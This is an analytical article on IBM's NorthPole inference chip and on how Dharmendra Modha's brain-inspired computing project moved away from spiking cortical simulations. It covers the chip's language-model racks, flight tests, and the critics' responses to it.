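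Ottati suggests that it would be fairer to compare NorthPole with another chip built only for inference, such as an experimental one from Nvidia. Nvidia's chip classified more images per joule than NorthPole, but it was a small test chip and much slower overall. Ottati also doubts the paper's proposal to use NorthPole, a 74-watt chip, in cameras and other small devices. In a demonstration described in Akopyan's slides, NorthPole ran Yolo-v4 on live video from two cameras while using less than five watts, which partly answers this doubt.

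### The memory limit and language models

NorthPole saves energy by never fetching weights from outside the chip, so users have to split a network across several chips if it doesn't fit in one chip's 192 megabytes of memory. Image networks such as ResNet-50 fit on one chip, but large language models don't. A model with eight billion weights takes up four gigabytes at four bits per weight, which would fill 21 chips without leaving room for intermediate results.

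In November 2025, DeBole and colleagues presented a rack of 288 NorthPole cards, each with one chip, for running such models. The rack uses 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. Their main example is IBM's Granite-3.3, which has eight billion parameters in 40 layers. Each layer occupies two cards and the output stage takes four, for a total of 84. Each card finishes its part of the calculation and passes a small set of numbers to the next, as on an assembly line.

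The rack runs three copies of this model, with 28 simultaneous users. Each user receives a new token, a word or part of a word, every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 a second. The 28 users are probably per copy, because a single server running a three-billion-parameter model also appears to serve about 28. It produces 28,356 tokens a second in total, with just under a millisecond between each user's tokens.

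Granite needs four times as many cards as its weights alone would fill, largely because a language model also stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and on NorthPole it too has to stay on the chip. DeBole and colleagues therefore had to trade text length against the number of users, and they allowed each user 2,048 tokens, which is only a few pages.

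Larger models need many more cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion parameters, would take 440 cards in two racks. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks. DeBole and colleagues argue that small models specialised for one task serve many businesses better. If so, the memory limit matters less, but NorthPole is still a poor fit for the largest models.

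Modha says NorthPole is 70 times as energy efficient as recent GPUs when running language models at the same latency, the delay before each token. The equal-latency condition accounts for much of that advantage. GPUs are most efficient when they handle many requests together, which makes each user wait longer, so they have to run inefficiently to match NorthPole's speed. The figure is therefore much more relevant to services that need very fast answers than to those whose users can wait.

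### Test flights

MIT Lincoln Laboratory has also tested NorthPole on its radar aircraft over Joint Base Cape Cod. The laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* reports that the chip detected test vehicles on the ground as fast as the sensor images came in. The laboratory also says the chip used "significantly less power than other commercial AI processors", but it doesn't give figures or name the other processors.

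It is unclear what part NorthPole played in a better-known test, a series of flights in which an AI agent steered an X-62, a modified fighter jet, towards another aircraft. Modha (2026) lists the flights among his collaborations, but Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights, does not mention NorthPole. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not mention it either, and refers only to "further chip integration" on the same aircraft under a separate test programme.

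### Why Modha left spikes behind

"We are driven not so much by neuroscience," Modha told the journal PNAS in November 2025, but by "the intrinsic mathematical potential of the architecture". The podcast Brains and Machines similarly introduced its May 2025 interview with him, *IBM Used Mathematics as Compass on Journey to NorthPole*, as an account of his "axiomatic approach" to design.

The Science paper sets out ten of these axioms, which are design principles. Akopyan's slides label four as brain-inspired: low precision, a modular array of parallel cores, memory near computation, and the wiring that links the cores. They label another, the wiring that delivers weights and programs, "silicon-optimized". The other five are engineering rules that don't refer to the brain, such as specialising in inference, never letting the cores stall, and designing the software together with the chip.

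The paper's clearest argument for departing from biology is about weights. As Neural Loop quotes it, the brain's chemistry suits "many slow analog neurons", each tied to its own fixed set of weights, while silicon suits fewer and faster digital ones. TrueNorth updates each neuron a thousand times a second, while NorthPole's circuits run at 400 million cycles a second. With circuits that fast, it makes sense to use each one for many neurons in turn and bring it new weights each time. The chip then has to store each weight only once, even if all 256 cores need it, which in some cases is like having 256 times the memory.

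According to the paper, this approach allows 3,000 times TrueNorth's computation, and networks 640 times larger, with only four times as many transistors. The 3,000-fold figure appears to compare theoretical peaks. NorthPole can do about 840 trillion two-bit operations a second, roughly 3,000 times the 268 billion that TrueNorth would reach if every synapse received a spike at every step. TrueNorth's designers never meant it to run that way, and NorthPole uses about a thousand times as much power, so the comparison is a poor measure of efficiency.

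A chip could move weights around and still use spiking neurons. Modha's team more likely dropped spikes because the networks people wanted to run by then didn't use them. The team had to work around spikes to run convolutional networks on TrueNorth, whereas on NorthPole it could take a network that others had already trained, round its weights and retrain it briefly. The extra work would have made sense if Modha had still been trying to reproduce the brain's way of signalling, but he no longer was.

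Modha argues that "Architecture trumps Moore's Law", meaning that a better design can improve a chip more than shrinking its transistors. The ResNet-50 results support this claim for that kind of task, since a 12-nanometre chip was more energy-efficient than a 4-nanometre one. Placing memory near computation probably accounts for much of the gain, and Modha's team has kept this feature of the brain longer than any other.

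| | Spikes | Learning | Wiring taken from anatomy | Memory beside computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Yes | Yes, by spike timing | Yes, from statistics of cat cortex in the larger 2009 network | No, it ran on conventional supercomputers |
| Compass/TrueNorth | Yes | No, training happened elsewhere | Only in some Compass runs, from a map of the macaque brain | Yes on the chip, no in the simulator |
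| NorthPole | No | No, training happens elsewhere | No, though the designers liken some of its wiring to grey and white matter | Yes, but weights move between cores |
| A real cortex | Yes | Yes, throughout life | It is the anatomy | Yes, each synapse stores and applies its own weight |

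## How did Modha later describe the early work, and did critics see a retreat?

As the chips moved away from biology, Modha gave the simulations less and less space in his accounts of the project. By 2026 he mentioned them only indirectly, through a prize one of them had won. His critics don't seem to have accused him of a retreat. They found separate faults with the simulations and with the chips, and some thought chips like TrueNorth followed the brain too closely.

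### How the simulations dropped out of the story

Modha (2011) published a timeline in *Evolution of Cognitive Computing* the same month IBM announced its first prototype chips. The timeline began with a 2006 conference at Almaden and listed the "mouse"-scale, "rat"-scale and "cat"-scale simulations alongside the phases of DARPA's SyNAPSE programme.

Modha wrote a much fuller retrospective for TrueNorth's launch in August 2014. He now dated the start of the quest to 2008 and described moving from neuroscience to supercomputing, then to a new architecture, a programming language and a chip. He left out the cat-scale run and discussed only one simulation, the 2012 Sequoia run, which he used to support his argument about energy. He called that run "human-scale", and the quotation marks are his.

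Animal comparisons continued for a while, but they now described hardware. Modha called the 2011 core "worm-scale", and Quartz reported in 2015 that his team had progressed from the scale of a bee's brain to that of a rodent's.

In *Brain-inspired Computing* (December 2014), Modha reviewed the project's first decade and moved its start back to 2004. He gave R&D Magazine a more personal account in *The Day that Changed Everything for Cognitive Computing Pioneer Dharmendra Modha* (2017), recalling that he had become "acutely aware of the finiteness of life" and wanted a project with perhaps a sliver of a chance of working. After a year of meditating on what to do, he settled on a brain-inspired computer, which IBM began funding in 2006.

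Modha told the magazine that the project had three elements: neuroscience, supercomputing and architecture. He explained the 12-gigawatt estimate and said the gap between computers and the brain was "really what led us to the third element".

Modha's claim doesn't fit the dates, because the simulation behind that estimate came more than a year after the first prototype chips. Piore had used a similar order in 2013, describing the 2012 simulation before DARPA's 2008 call. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because the earlier cortical simulations had already shown how badly conventional machines suit this kind of network.

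It is also doubtful that he wanted a chip from the beginning. Clark (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that Modha had been seeking a chip with the power, speed and capability of the human brain since 2004. But in 2009, IEEE Spectrum had reported only that he decided to build a brain and that DARPA approached him afterwards. In 2007, Modha himself had left open what kind of computer would be needed.

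By 2019, Modha's summaries no longer mentioned the simulations. The title of that year's article in IEEE Computer described going "from zero to 64 million neurons in 10 years". Zero is correct for neurons in hardware, but the team had simulated 1.6 billion in 2009. In the abstract, Modha and his colleagues listed the fields their research had covered but left out supercomputing, which had been the second stage of the journey in his 2014 summary.

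The pattern continued in 2025. In *EE Times Interview by Sunny Bains*, Modha (2025) summed up his Brains and Machines interview as a journey "through DARPA SyNAPSE, TrueNorth, and NorthPole". The same day, in *Computer History Museum Interview*, Modha (2025) announced an oral history that the museum had recorded to mark NorthPole's induction.

Modha published his farewell to IBM on 16 July 2026, exactly 22 years after he founded the project. He wrote that he and his colleagues had "pioneered AI inference", and he cited the three chips and more than $225 million of government funding since 2008. He included the Gordon Bell Prize in a list of honours without saying the team had won it for the cat-scale simulation. He presented his map of the long-distance connections in the macaque brain, which links 383 regions, as a "fun fact" because IBM had used it as a logo for its centenary.

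In August 2026, Modha announced that he was the founder and chief executive of a stealth start-up, in a post whose only text was "Nothing to see here." It is his third company, after one in Mumbai in 1990 and one in San Jose in 2000. His current biography calls him an "AI inference chip pioneer", which describes his work on NorthPole well but not the project's first years, when the team was simulating cortex.

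Across these accounts, Modha kept citing the brain's low energy use and the faults of the von Neumann architecture, and he kept saying that he had not built a brain.

Modha has not explained why his later accounts leave out the cat-scale simulation. Markram's attack may have made it awkward to mention, but by 2014 the team could also talk about the much larger Sequoia simulation. Modha later stopped mentioning that one too, although it had drawn far less criticism, which suggests that he had mostly lost interest in including simulations when he described his work.

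### Claims about simulating brains

In his 2009 letter, as Scientific American reproduces it, Markram predicted that Modha would next want to claim he had simulated a human brain. Modha could have made that claim about the 2012 Sequoia run but did not. In 2014 he wrote that his team had "not built the brain, or any brain". He had said much the same about the rat and cat simulations, so he had few claims of his own to withdraw. IBM had more to withdraw from its publicity. Markram does not seem to have commented on the later chips.

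In November 2012 a New Yorker article raised a different objection to Compass. The system had more neurons than any earlier one, but IBM had not reported any experiments testing what the network could do. The article compared this to owning the biggest set of Lego in town with no idea what to build.

The criticism is accurate for the largest runs, which performed no task. Compass was mainly a tool for testing a chip design. That is a good defence of the software, but it doesn't explain why anyone needed to simulate two billion cores at once, except to show that the simulator could handle them.

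The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung raised a problem for both sides of the 2009 quarrel. In a book excerpt in Scientific American, he argued that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how researchers would know whether they were making progress. His main target was Markram's Blue Brain, which he said lacked a well-defined criterion of success, but he also wrote that the supposed mouse and cat simulations were "not even in the ballpark".

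Modha's later claims about chips are much easier to test than a claim that a simulation resembles cortex, because an engineer can measure how many images a chip classifies correctly and how much energy it uses.

### The aim of brain-like cognition

Modha's ambitions for machine cognition changed more than his claims about simulation. In 2013 he told Piore that a brain can pick out a predator in tall grass without anyone telling it what to look for. "It isn't programmed," he said. "It learns to escape and avoid the lion." He hoped for computers that would form associations and memories from many senses at once. Such a computer might monitor the world's water supply through sensors and learn to warn of tsunamis from signs scientists had not yet identified.

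The chips that followed could not learn, and in 2026 he described the work as inference.

Quartz came closest to teasing him about this. It recalled that the bee-scale hardware could play Pong about as well as a person and said there was "no word" on whether the rodent-scale version had mastered newer video games.

*Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2017, made a more serious version of the argument, but about the whole field. The magazine described spiking chips as "something of a solution looking for a problem" until deep learning arrived. Much of the field then began to define success as supplying efficient chips for deep learning. One example was IBM's showpiece for TrueNorth, a deep network that classified images. IBM declined to comment.

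Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that neuromorphic chips might one day produce more sophisticated AI than deep learning. He wanted engineers to build chips that do what neurons do and see what they could gain. Modha took the opposite approach with NorthPole.

That choice has a good defence. Deep learning became very good at recognising patterns, which is much of what Modha had wanted from a brain-like machine. A rack of NorthPole cards running a language model can answer questions in plain English, which none of his cortical simulations came close to doing. But the model gets this ability from training on other machines. NorthPole makes the trained model faster and cheaper to run, which is a useful but smaller aim than building a machine that learns from the world as an animal does.

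### Brain-like hardware

When TrueNorth appeared in 2014, Modha presented the chip's likeness to the brain as an achievement. In *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons*, he told Grant that his team had "come closest to approaching its structure in silicon". Grant objected that the chip did not rival even the brains of animals with far fewer than a million neurons, because its connections were too few and too rigid. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, a large neuromorphic project at the University of Manchester, called the chip "an impressive piece of silicon".

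In *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014), Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, called TrueNorth "very limited in many ways" and said its performance was "not what it seems". He doubted that IBM's approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave IEEE Spectrum a more specific objection in 2017. He said TrueNorth's demonstrations used a very early form of deep learning, and that the chip's energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was considered. Dally was not a neutral critic, since Nvidia sells the graphics processors that neuromorphic chip designers hoped to replace.

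IBM's researchers had already reported near state-of-the-art accuracy in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*. Modha told R&D Magazine that TrueNorth could classify 1,200 to 2,600 images a second, enough to follow 50 to 100 cameras at once, while using 25 to 275 milliwatts. The chip was efficient on these images, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and Dally had reason to doubt that it would be as efficient on harder tasks.

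TrueNorth's users had mixed experiences. Brian Van Essen, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore, praised its very low power consumption in eTeknix's *IBM Wants to Put a ‘Rodent Brain’ in Your Phone*. Two years later he told IEEE Spectrum that choosing a suitable network and moving it to the chip was still "a challenge". Furber said that no neuromorphic system had a compelling high-volume use in which it beat the alternatives, and that all had fairly small user bases. IBM counted more than 130 TrueNorth users in 2016. Modha now says NorthPole has more than 100, so the newer chip's user base apparently remains small too.

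IEEE Spectrum also reported a common complaint about the whole field, that its researchers were like early aviators who copied birds' flapping wings instead of studying lift and thrust. On this view, researchers were wrong to imitate spikes without knowing whether they are central to how the mind works or an accident of biology. LeCun and Dally remained doubtful in a later debate on neuromorphic computing. Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high performance computing* lists both on the side urging caution.

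NorthPole dropped the feature that had made deep learning hard to run on TrueNorth, so the deep-learning researchers would have had little reason to call it a retreat. It looks more like a concession to them. Modha could not have satisfied both these researchers, who complained of too much biology, and Markram, who had complained of too little.

Researchers and journalists still disagree about whether to call NorthPole neuromorphic. IEEE Spectrum's 2017 article treats the spiking neuron as the basic building block of neuromorphic computing, which would exclude NorthPole. Neural Loop calls it neuromorphic anyway, and so does the 2025 PNAS article in which Modha said that neuroscience was not his main guide. Modha prefers "brain-inspired, silicon-optimized", although he still uses "neuromorphic" in his biography. The looser use is defensible if placing memory beside computation is enough to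 make a chip neuromorphic, but that standard also covers chips designed without the brain in mind.

Modha's stated priorities changed too. In 2015 he told eTeknix that his team wanted to get "as close to the brain as possible while maintaining flexibility". In 2017 he told R&D Magazine that the point was never to compete with existing computers, but he now measures NorthPole directly against graphics processors.

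### Was it the plan all along?

Rather than retreating, Modha may have been building a chip throughout and dropped biological detail when the engineering required it. The dates support much of this account from 2008 onwards. IBM won its first SyNAPSE grant a year before Markram's letter, so the letter can't have driven Modha to chips. When he announced the cat-scale run, Modha presented it as one of two milestones that "indicate the feasibility of building a cognitive computing chip". He had already said in 2007 that biophysical realism was not the aim, and he told eTeknix that useful computation doesn't require modelling the physics, chemistry and biology of neurons.

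The 2008 plan doesn't explain everything that Modha's team later dropped. DARPA's acronym stood partly for "adaptive" and "plastic", which refer to hardware that changes with experience, and one of the 2011 prototypes could learn. Modha could answer that TrueNorth met DARPA's target of a million neurons on one chip, and that learning was still on his list in 2014. In 2023, however, his team presented a chip without the hardware needed for training. Learning, unlike ion channels, had been part of the plan, so "retreat" is a fair word for dropping it, even if his critics didn't use that word.
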